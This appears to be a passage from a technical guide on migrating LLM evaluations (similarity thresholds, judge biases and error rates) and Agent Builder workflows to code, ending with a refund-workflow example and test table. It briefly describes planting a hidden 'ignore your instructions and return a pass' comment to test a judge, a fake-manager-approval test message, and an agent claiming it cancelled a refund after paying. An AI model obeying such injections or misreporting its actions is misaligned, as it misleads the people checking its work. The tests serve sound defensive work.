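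OpenAI used the rapidfuzz library for its `fuzzy_match` metric. The ROUGE figures exclude the full stop. A tool that counts it as a word would give a ROUGE-1 score of 0.80 and change the verdict, so two versions of the same measure can produce different results near the threshold.

Euclidean distance is the easiest to get wrong because lower values mean closer texts. Promptfoo's *Similarity (embeddings)* confirms that the threshold for this measure is a maximum. For vectors of length 1, which the table assumes, a distance of 0.8 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.68, so a developer who changed `similar` to `similar:euclidean` and kept the 0.8 would loosen the test without noticing.

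The output is also wrong, but the embedding measure gives it the highest similarity of all. Embeddings mainly capture topic, and both sentences are about the colour of the sky. The other measures give the output low scores, but they would also give low scores to a correct answer in different words, so this doesn't show that they can detect the error.

### Setting a new threshold

To choose a threshold, the team scores a set of outputs that people have already labelled good or bad and counts the mistakes at several possible values. Promptfoo can record a raw similarity without affecting the verdict if the assertion has a named `metric` and a `weight` of 0. An invented set of 25 good and 15 bad answers might give:

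| Threshold | Good answers that fail | Bad answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 of 25 | 9 of 15 |
| 0.80 | 2 of 25 | 4 of 15 |
| 0.85 | 5 of 25 | 1 of 15 |
| 0.90 | 12 of 25 | 0 of 15 |

If a bad answer could cost a customer money, a threshold of 0.85 is the better choice, and someone can review the good answers that fail. For a low-stakes check on wording, 0.80 may be enough. The team should then test the chosen threshold on labelled answers that weren't used to choose it, because with only 15 bad answers, the threshold that looks best does so partly by chance.

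Sometimes no threshold works for a similarity grader. hamel.dev's *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* recommends writing pass/fail checks for the specific faults an application produces and using similarity scores mainly for search. Its example is an assistant for estate agents that offers unavailable viewings. Code can check the offers against the calendar, but a similarity score would probably miss the error. A migration is a good time to replace such a grader instead of copying it.

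### Biases in model judges

Model judges can grade answers that string comparison can't, but they make their own errors. Promptfoo lists four known biases: a preference for long answers, for the first or last answer in a comparison, for text from the judge's own model family, and for a confident tone.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) examined the first two by testing 21 judges on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. The preference for longer answers had almost disappeared. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, although the study tried only one set of instructions. Position still affected some judges' verdicts. Each pair of answers was shown in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 percentage points away from that, and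 Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away.

Position bias affects only judges that compare answers, such as Promptfoo's `select-best`. You can remove most of it by running the comparison in both orders and counting a win only when the verdict stays the same.

Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement with people overstates a judge's ability. On MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with expert preferences, agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. That gap is probably inflated, because their agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie. If chance agreement is one third, as they assume, 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, well above the 0.48 they report. Their advice to publish kappa next to the agreement rate is still sound.

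Promptfoo's list omits what may be the most damaging bias for a pass/fail eval, which is how strict the judge is. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's school-leaving exam and 11 of them score 1,400 English essays, at least three times each. On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks and the strictest 189 points below. All 12 ranked the essays about equally well, with correlations to the human marks between 0.47 and 0.56, so a team that checked only the correlation would have missed the differences in strictness.

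At a pass mark of 600, one of the strict judges wrongly failed 56 per cent of all essays, going by the human marks. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-scored essays to correct for strictness. This cut the wrongly failed share to 10 per cent but raised the wrongly passed share from 1 to 16 per cent, so about a quarter of the verdicts were still wrong. The human marks came from online practice sites and are imperfect, but the differences between judges do not depend on them. A team faces those differences when it replaces one judge with another.

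Model judges do much better with narrow criteria. In *SLR-Eval*, the judges decided whether a response satisfied one stated criterion at a time, whereas an essay mark combines many impressions into one number. A single model verdict matched a human reviewer on 89.9 per cent of criteria, with a kappa of 0.74, almost exactly the level of agreement between the two human reviewers. Promptfoo likewise advises using a separate judge for each quality and a scale with only two or three levels.

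A team can check for the remaining biases by adding a few examples to its labelled set. A confident wrong answer and a hesitant correct one test whether tone affects the score. A bad answer with a hidden comment telling the judge to ignore its instructions and return a pass tests whether the judge can be manipulated. This matters because the judge reads the application's output, so anyone who can influence that output can try to influence the score. If the eval compares suppliers, the team should also measure the judge's errors separately for each supplier's answers.

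### What repeated scoring can and cannot fix

A judge's score for a single answer is often less stable than its average score over many answers. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions whose answers are lists, had one judge score 9,045 answers from each of three models five times. Each model's average score varied by at most 0.0017, but 10 to 14 per cent of individual answers did not always get the same score.

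Small test sets benefit less from this averaging. The German public-sector benchmark *MÖVE* (2026) scored 200 cases per task ten times with GPT-4o mini, and the uncertainty in the average scores was about as large as the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking. The least stable results are in *Rating Roulette* (2025), where even the most consistent judge gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3 per cent of the MT-Bench cases.

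Lowering the judge's temperature makes its verdicts more consistent. Earlier research summarised by Norman and colleagues found that judges gave the same verdict more than 95 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0, but as little as 70 per cent of the time at 1. Promptfoo's built-in OpenAI judge runs with reasoning switched on and sends no temperature. To set one, a developer has to define the judge in full, with `reasoning.effort` set to `none`. They should then check whether the judge is less accurate without reasoning.

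Majority voting is the other common remedy. If a judge is right about a particular answer 80 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three votes will be right about 90 per cent of the time. Voting doesn't help if the judge misreads that answer every time, and three votes still cost three times as much as one. Sunkavalli found that repetition made the scores consistent, but on most of the essay sets they were still less accurate than a second trained human's. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias but repeated its verdicts almost perfectly.

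Running the judge three times on the saved outputs, each time with `--no-cache`, is enough to find the unstable cases. If many verdicts change between runs, the judge's instructions are probably vague. Promptfoo's example of a vague criterion is "Is this a good answer?", which it replaces with a list of steps the answer must include and things it must not invent. Rewriting the criterion usually helps more than adding votes.

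### Measuring false passes and false failures

A single agreement rate hides the difference between two kinds of error. A false pass is a bad answer that the judge accepts, and it can let a faulty release through. A false failure is a good answer that the judge rejects, and it wastes a reviewer's time. Suppose people have labelled 100 outputs, again invented:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
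| 60 good answers | 57 | 3 |
| 40 bad answers | 12 | 28 |

The judge agrees with people on 85 of the 100 answers. It wrongly fails 5 per cent of the good ones, which most teams could accept, but wrongly passes 30 per cent of the bad ones. That second rate may be acceptable for a check on friendly tone, but it is far too high for a check that a support bot never reveals another customer's data.

These error rates also distort the overall pass rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) demonstrates. If θ is the true share of good answers, the judge's pass rate p combines the good answers it rightly passes and the bad ones it wrongly passes:

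p = 0.95 × θ + 0.30 × (1 − θ)

If this judge passes 78 per cent of answers, then θ = (0.78 − 0.30) ÷ (0.95 − 0.30) ≈ 0.74, so the real share of good answers is probably closer to 74 per cent.

That correction is rough because the sample has only 40 bad answers. The true false-pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 45 per cent, which puts the corrected figure between about 66 and 78 per cent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that corrections become unstable when the judge is poor, and that the judge's error rates on one model's answers may not hold for another's. A team that switches its application from GPT-4.1 to GPT-6 Luna should therefore label some of Luna's answers too.

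Even if a judge correctly rejects all 30 bad answers in a small sample, its real false-pass rate could still be almost 10 per cent. Tests for serious harm need more bad examples and, where possible, a check in ordinary code alongside the judge.

For graders that give partial credit, OpenAI also suggests collecting several answers that experts have ranked and confirming that the grader puts them in the same order.

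### Judges that are about to retire

A carefully checked judge is reliable only while the model behind it stays the same. For the judges about to retire, OpenAI suggests these replacements:

| Judge model | Leaves the API | OpenAI's suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 December 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| GPT-5 mini | 11 December 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra |
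| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 14 January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |

The dates also apply to the dated snapshots of these models, so pinning a judge to `gpt-5-2025-08-07` gives no extra time. OpenAI offers the replacements for general use, and there is no reason to expect them to be equally strict as judges. All five version changes that Sunkavalli examined shifted the scores, by 19 to 133 points out of 1,000. The largest shift came from upgrading Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to the next version. An older Sonnet model became unavailable midway through the study.

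While the old judge model still works, a team can use it to separate the effect of new instructions from the effect of a new model. The team first scores the saved outputs using the old model with Promptfoo's instructions, then scores them again after changing only the model.

Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric* lists GPT-5 as the default judge for users with an OpenAI key, while its overview of model-graded metrics lists GPT-6 Sol. A team that relies on the default should check which model its installed version calls. Promptfoo's example of majority voting uses three judges, GPT-5.4, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, and requires two passes. From 11 December only one of these judges will still work, so every test that uses this setup will fail.

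After the migration, the team should keep a fixed set of labelled outputs and rescore it on a schedule and whenever the judge changes. Promptfoo suggests a weekly run and an alert if the average score moves by more than 0.1. That alert is too coarse for many evals. It would miss the four-point change in the 200-output example and, on a scale from 0 to 1, three of Sunkavalli's five version changes. Comparing each essay's old and new scores worked better. Twenty essays gave a good chance of detecting four of the five changes, and the smallest change needed about 100.

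### When the migration is done

A green result in Promptfoo is too little to declare a migration finished. It is reasonable to do so once all of these conditions hold:

1. Every test case in the inventory runs or has a recorded reason for its removal, and the case that is meant to fail does fail.
2. Exact-match assertions reproduce all the old verdicts on saved outputs. Where no outputs survive, someone has checked them by hand on a few right and wrong answers.
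3. A person has read every disagreement between the old and new graders, or a representative sample if there are hundreds, and the team has fixed or accepted each cause.
4. Each similarity threshold comes from labelled examples.
5. The team has measured each judge's false passes and false failures on labelled answers that it did not use to write the instructions. It set the acceptable limits before it saw the results.
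6. Three runs of the unchanged application all pass the release check, and a version with a deliberate fault does not.
7. The configuration names the judge model, and someone is responsible for checking its retirement date and rescoring the labelled set.
8. Reports start a new series at the changeover instead of joining the old and new scores in one line.

The required pass rate may also need to change. In the 200-output example, lowering it from 80 to 76 per cent would be fair if the new judge is just stricter about borderline replies, but not if the 14 extra failures are real faults that the old grader missed. The team should therefore check whether the third condition holds before changing the rate.

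## Moving workflows out of Agent Builder

Agent Builder was a visual canvas on which developers built AI agents by connecting steps called nodes. OpenAI launched it in beta on 6 October 2025 and announced just under eight months later that it would close both Agent Builder and hosted Evals. OpenAI's *Migrate from Agent Builder* confirms that the product "shut down on November 30, 2026". OpenAI had published nothing as definite about hosted Evals.

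At the launch, OpenAI showed a customer-service workflow. It began with a check for attempts to manipulate the model. A classification agent then sorted the message, and an if/else node sent it to one of three agents, for returns, customer retention or general questions. It ended with a check for invented facts in the answer.

OpenAI explained in a tutorial that publishing a workflow created a named version with its own workflow ID, and that developers could share that version, deploy it or replace it with an earlier one. OpenAI ran the published workflow on its own servers, so a small team could offer an agent to customers without building a backend, the server software behind an application.

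### What closed and what still works

| Component | Status on 6 December 2026 | What it means for users |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Builder canvas | Closed | Nobody can open, edit or export a workflow there |
| Workflows hosted by OpenAI | Closed with Agent Builder | Applications that used a workflow ID need a new backend |
| Prompt objects | Due to close on 30 November | Prompts belong in the application's code |
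| ChatKit | Available | The chat window can stay, but the team must run the backend |
| Agents SDK | Available | Exported workflows can run in the team's own application |

A team can find applications that depended on the closed parts by searching its code for `wf_`, `pmpt_` and `chatkit/sessions`. The first two are the prefixes of workflow and prompt identifiers in OpenAI's examples, and the third is part of the address that opened a hosted chat. The closure notice does not mention vector stores, the searchable document collections that many workflows used, so they should still be in the team's OpenAI account.

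### ChatKit now needs its own backend

ChatKit is OpenAI's toolkit for embedding a chat window in a website or app. OpenAI's *ChatKit* describes two setups. In the simpler one, the team's server checked who the user was, sent OpenAI a workflow ID and received a temporary key for the chat window, and Agent Builder handled everything else. Teams that used this setup must now switch to the other, in which they run the agent themselves.

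OpenAI's *Advanced integrations with ChatKit* sets out the work:

1. Install the `openai-chatkit` package on a Python server.
2. Write a server class with a `respond` method, which passes each new message to the agent and streams the answer back.
3. Give the server a web address, such as `/chatkit`, and enter it as `apiURL` in the chat window's settings.
4. Connect a database for the conversations, and file storage if users can upload files.

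OpenAI's sample code needs changes before customers use it. It keeps conversations in memory, so a restart deletes them, and it gives the agent only the 20 most recent items of a conversation. It also passes an empty context to the server. A real application should pass the user's identity there and use it to stop customers from opening each other's chats.

Agent Builder had no separate fee at launch. Customers paid for the models they used and, according to AI Agent Index's *Agent Builder*, for storage. Self-hosting the backend adds a server bill and takes someone's time. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Deprecation notice: Agent Builder*, che.kulhan, who ran ChatKit for several clients, wrote that self-hosting would make the tool "economically unviable". che.kulhan also complained that OpenAI had dropped the product after about six months, though it was closer to eight. Another member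 replied that all the clients could share one backend, with each client's instructions and tools stored as data.

Che.kulhan built a server and put it on a virtual machine at IBM. The main problem was the cold start, the delay while an idle server restarts. The delay fell from 30 seconds to just under 20, which che.kulhan still considered far too long. Keeping the machine running all the time would have cost $15 to $30 a month.

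Michael_Giraldo had better results with AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that starts a program when a request arrives. A test on 23 June 2026 sent 20 requests at once and caused 20 cold starts of about 2.5 to 3.4 seconds each. Every request succeeded, and che.kulhan decided to move to Lambda. The requests only checked that the server was working, so a customer's first real answer would take longer. These are two developers' accounts, and neither tested both services under the same conditions. Giraldo also wrote that Agent Builder had been "much easier".

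### Moving stored prompts into code

An application used a prompt object by sending OpenAI its identifier, a version number and the values of any variables. The replacement is an ordinary function that builds the messages, as in this example based on OpenAI's *Migrate from prompt objects*:

```python
from openai import OpenAI

client = OpenAI()

def support_prompt(customer_name, issue):
    return [
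        {"role": "system",
         "content": "Answer briefly. Do not invent refund rules."},
        {"role": "user",
         "content": f"Customer: {customer_name}. Issue: {issue}."},
    ]

response = client.responses.create(
    model="gpt-6-luna",
    input=support_prompt("Acme", "billing question"),
)
```

In OpenAI's example, the new request names a model but the old one did not, so a team should look for the old model and its settings as well as the prompt text. OpenAI recommends keeping all prompts in one folder and putting fixed text before variable text. Requests that begin identically can use its prompt cache, which lowers their cost.

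Agencies with many clients may prefer a database to a folder. Analystfirst, a developer in the forum's thread on prompt objects, keeps each client's configuration in one database row and argues that this also makes it easier to change model suppliers. Another developer in the thread asked how to keep clients' trust when work they had paid for would disappear in less than a year.

### Continuing in code with the Agents SDK

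The closest replacement for a workflow with fixed steps is the Agents SDK, an open-source library for building agents that run inside a developer's own application. Until the shutdown, developers could copy a workflow out of Agent Builder's Code dialog as TypeScript or Python. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Migrate from Agent Builder* warned that the copied code might not preserve every behaviour.

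A team with an export can proceed as follows:

1. Install the SDK with `npm install @openai/agents` for TypeScript or `pip install openai-agents` for Python.
2. Copy the export into the application and fix any errors that stop it from running.
3. Replace models that OpenAI has retired or is about to retire.
4. Set up the API key and the login details for each outside service.
5. Connect the code to ChatKit or another interface.
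6. Test every branch with test accounts before customers use it.

The second step may take some work. The forum post *Bugs in Agent Builder Exported Code (TypeScript)* reports that the exporter did not escape backticks inside prompts, which made the code invalid, and that it got types and property names wrong. In *Chat history not being referenced in Agent Builder*, another user suspected that the generated code overwrote the conversation history at each call. The forum marks that thread as resolved, but a test should still include a second message that makes sense only with the first, such as "And the other order?"

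Old model names are a more urgent problem. OpenAI's tutorial used gpt-5 for one of its agents, and an export of that workflow would stop working on 11 December. Python users may also need to check their version, because a poster in the Agent Builder thread found that `openai-guardrails` 0.2.1 did not install cleanly on Python 3.14.

Most nodes have a simple counterpart in code. The left and middle columns follow OpenAI's *Node reference*:

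| Node | What it did | Counterpart in code |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Accepted the user's text and added it to the history | A function argument and a conversation store |
| Agent | Ran a model with instructions and tools | `Agent` in the SDK |
| File search | Searched a vector store | The file search tool with the same store ID |
| Guardrails | Checked for personal data, manipulation or invented facts | An SDK guardrail or a separate function |
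| MCP | Connected to outside services such as Gmail | A connection to the same MCP server |
| If/else, While | Chose a branch or repeated steps | `if` and `while` |
| Human approval | Asked the user before continuing | A confirmation screen or the SDK's approval function |
| Transform, Set state | Reshaped or stored data | Ordinary variables and functions |

On the Agent Builder canvas, a developer could put a guardrail after any step. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails in the SDK run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that gives the final answer. A guardrail from the middle of the old workflow therefore has to go next to the tool it protects or into the code between two agents.

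Teams that leave Agent Builder mainly lose the canvas. Ramp, a customer that OpenAI quoted at the launch, valued it because product managers, lawyers and engineers could all follow the same diagram. A team that moves to code should keep an up-to-date diagram if people who don't program have to approve changes.

### Recreating the workflow as a Workspace Agent

People create Workspace Agents in ChatGPT by describing a task. These agents suit internal work such as preparing a weekly report or sorting purchase requests. A team needs a ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Edu workspace and permission to create agents. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) gives 6 May 2026 as the start of credit-based pricing, so billing differs from Agent Builder's.

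The conversion takes place in a chat:

1. Open Agents in ChatGPT's sidebar and select Create.
2. Ask ChatGPT to convert the workflow into an agent, and paste in the exported code or a written description.
3. Read the proposed plan and any behaviour that ChatGPT marks as needing changes.
4. Connect the apps and tools, and choose whose account each one uses.
5. Select Preview and try cases from the old workflow.
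6. Select Create when the results are right.

With end-user accounts, each person signs in to use the agent and acts with their own permissions. With an agent-owned account, all the agent's users share one login, so a builder who connects a personal mailbox may let colleagues read or send email from it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* recommends a service account, which belongs to no individual, with as little access as possible. An agent in Slack can use only shared connections.

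Workspace Agents keep some of Agent Builder's conveniences, including hosting and a version history that lets a team republish an earlier version. But they are a poor replacement for a customer-facing chat. Only people in the organisation can open the agent in ChatGPT. Another program can start the agent through an API, but as of August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trigger workspace agent runs*, the program could not retrieve the agent's answer. It received a link to the ChatGPT conversation and, with a beta setting, a status such as "completed".

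Tests may need to check that the API can start a run. In *Workspace Agents API trigger consistently returns HTTP 409*, a Business customer reported that the API rejected every request, although the same agent worked in the browser. This is only one report, and the fault may have been specific to that workspace.

### Why fixed branches may not carry over

An if/else node in Agent Builder checked a written condition, such as whether an amount was above 100. A model might have supplied the amount, but the same amount always led to the same branch.

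A Workspace Agent receives that condition as part of its instructions, and a model decides what to do next. The model will usually follow a clear rule, but it may misread the amount, skip a step or treat an unusual request as an exception. OpenAI therefore warns that workflows with "strong determinism at their core" may not transfer faithfully.

Builders can enforce some rules outside the model's instructions. Actions that change something in a connected app require approval by default, and builders should leave that setting on for payments and deletions. Action constraints can limit what the agent asks an app to do, for example by allowing emails only to addresses at one company. Constraints do not filter what the app returns, so if one blocks searches for "confidential", another permitted search can still return an email that contains the word.

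The outside tool should enforce any rule that would have serious consequences if broken. For example, a team can connect its own refund service, which rejects any refund the agent requests above the limit. If most of the workflow consists of such rules, the Agents SDK is the better choice.

### The Agents API for long sessions

OpenAI's Agents API is a third option for tasks that last hours or days, such as investigating a server failure. OpenAI runs the harness, the program that calls tools for the model, saves progress and shortens old context when a session grows too long. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) says there is no fee beyond the tokens and tools an agent uses. Sandboxes hosted by OpenAI cost extra, at its standard container rates.

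Agent Builder exports use the SDK, so they do not run on the Agents API, and a team has to start from a description of the workflow. OpenAI's *Agents API* offers data residency only in the United States and does not support Zero Data Retention, OpenAI's option for not storing customers' data. Running the sandbox on the team's own machines doesn't change that. The Agents API is in beta, as Agent Builder was at its launch, so a team should keep its instructions and tools where it can reuse them.

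| | Agents SDK | Workspace Agent | Agents API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for | Customer-facing apps and fixed processes | Repeated tasks inside an organisation | Long tasks with many steps |
| Use of an old export | Runs after fixes and testing | Serves as a description | Requires a new implementation |
| Who hosts the agent | The team | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Fixed branches | Ordinary code | Mostly instructions to a model | Instructions, plus checks in the team's tools |
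| Main costs | Models, tools and a server | ChatGPT plan and credits | Models, tools and any sandbox |

### Rebuilding without an export

Some teams missed the deadline, and others may have tried to export and failed. In the forum thread *Agent builder*, a user reported that code generation failed for a workflow with a skill (a packaged set of instructions) attached. Backing up many workflows by script was also difficult. In *Public API for Agent Builder*, a user looking for a way to list workflows and read their settings had found no API for it.

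OpenAI advises these teams to rebuild from whatever requirements and configuration they still have. The following order avoids writing code before anyone knows what it should do:

1. **Collect the evidence.** Screenshots, design notes, saved test results and chat logs all help. Records in connected systems, such as sent emails or issued refunds, show what the workflow actually did.
2. **Draw the steps in order.** For each one, write down what it received and what it passed on. People who used the workflow can often remember questions it asked them.
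3. **Write down every branch.** "Large refunds need approval" is too vague. The note should give the amount and say what happens at exactly that amount.
4. **Add the failures.** Every tool needs a rule for a timeout, an empty result and an error.
5. **Add the refusals.** For every approval, the note should state what happens when the person declines or never answers.
6. **Turn each line into a test case,** then build the new workflow.

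The evidence will sometimes conflict. If the notes set a limit of 50 but the payment records include unapproved refunds of 80, someone responsible for refunds has to decide which rule the new version should follow, because copying the old behaviour could preserve a fault.

### A refund workflow as an example

Suppose a shop's support staff used Agent Builder to handle refund requests. An employee pasted in a customer's message, a classifier sorted it and a lookup found the order. The employee then approved or declined the payment. The shop has no export, but the staff remember enough to write this specification:

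| Step | Normal result | If it fails or someone refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Labels the message `refund` or `other` and copies the order number | Send the message to the support queue |
| Lookup | Finds an order delivered in the last 30 days and not yet refunded | Send the message to the support queue without asking for approval |
| Approval | The employee sees the order and amount and approves | Close the request without a payment |
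| Payment | Pays the refund once | Check the payment provider's records before trying again |

With the Agents SDK, the central part could look like this. The `shop` module stands for the company's own functions:

```python
from typing import Literal

from agents import Agent, Runner
from pydantic import BaseModel

import shop

class Request(BaseModel):
    category: Literal["refund", "other"]
    order_id: str | None

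classifier = Agent(
    name="Refund classifier",
    model="gpt-6-luna",
    instructions=(
        "Decide whether the customer is asking for a refund. "
        "Copy the order number if the message contains one."
    ),
    output_type=Request,
)

async def receive_message(message, customer_id):
    request = (await Runner.run(classifier, message)).final_output
    if request.category != "refund" or request.order_id is None:
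        return shop.send_to_support(message)

    order = shop.find_order(request.order_id, customer_id)
    if order is None or order.refunded or order.days_since_delivery > 30:
        return shop.send_to_support(message)

    return shop.ask_employee(order)

def record_decision(order_id, approved):
    if approved is not True or shop.is_refunded(order_id):
        return shop.close_without_payment(order_id)
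    return shop.pay_refund(order_id, idempotency_key=f"refund-{order_id}")
```

The model only classifies the message and copies the order number. Ordinary code applies the 30-day rule. The application calls `record_decision` when the employee clicks a button, which may be hours later. Anything other than a clear approval closes the request. The idempotency key lets the payment provider recognise a repeated request, so a double click does not pay the customer twice. The lookup also takes the customer's ID, which prevents a refund on someone else's order. A real version would catch errors from the classifier and the lookup, and send the affected messages to support too.

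When an agent chooses its own tools instead of following a fixed path, the SDK can pause the run before a payment if the developer marks the payment tool with `needs_approval=True`. The run then returns a list of pending actions and a saved state. The application approves or rejects each action and resumes the run from that state.

OpenAI's sample code for this feature prints "Approval required" and then approves every action automatically, which keeps the example short. If a team copies it unchanged, nobody will review the actions. The loop has to wait for a person's decision and call `state.reject` if they decline.

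Agent Builder's approval node showed the approval request to whoever was using the workflow. That works here because employees use it, but in a customer-facing version, customers would have approved their own refunds. That version needs a separate approval screen for staff.

### Test cases for the refund workflow

These tests should run against a test account at the payment provider:

| Test case | Expected result | Payments |
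|---|---|---|
| Valid request, employee approves | The customer receives the refund | 1 |
| **Valid request, employee declines** | **The request closes and no payment occurs** | **0** |
| Valid request, employee never answers | The request stays open | 0 |
| Employee clicks Approve twice | The second click has no effect | 1 |
| "Where is my parcel?" | The message goes to support | 0 |
| Request without an order number | The message goes to support | 0 |
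| Another customer's order number | The message goes to support | 0 |
| Order delivered 31 days ago | The message goes to support | 0 |
| Order lookup times out | The message goes to support | 0 |
| Message claims that a manager has already approved, employee declines | The employee still has to decide, and the request closes | 0 |
| Payment provider times out after approval | Staff check its records before a retry | 0 or 1, never 2 |

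The payment count has to come from the provider's records, because an agent can reply that it has cancelled a refund after the money has already left the account. OpenAI likewise advises developers to confirm which tools the agent called and with what data, and to check that a rejected action changed nothing. If payments go through a queue, the tester should check the records again after the queue is empty.

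One run of the declined case is a good check of the code above, because the branch after the employee's decision does not use a model. A Workspace Agent needs many more runs. If it wrongly paid after a refusal in one run out of 20, 59 runs would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault. Even then, the refund service should require proof of approval before it pays. Once the new workflow is live, the declined case belongs in the release check, for example as a Promptfoo test in the file where every test must pass.
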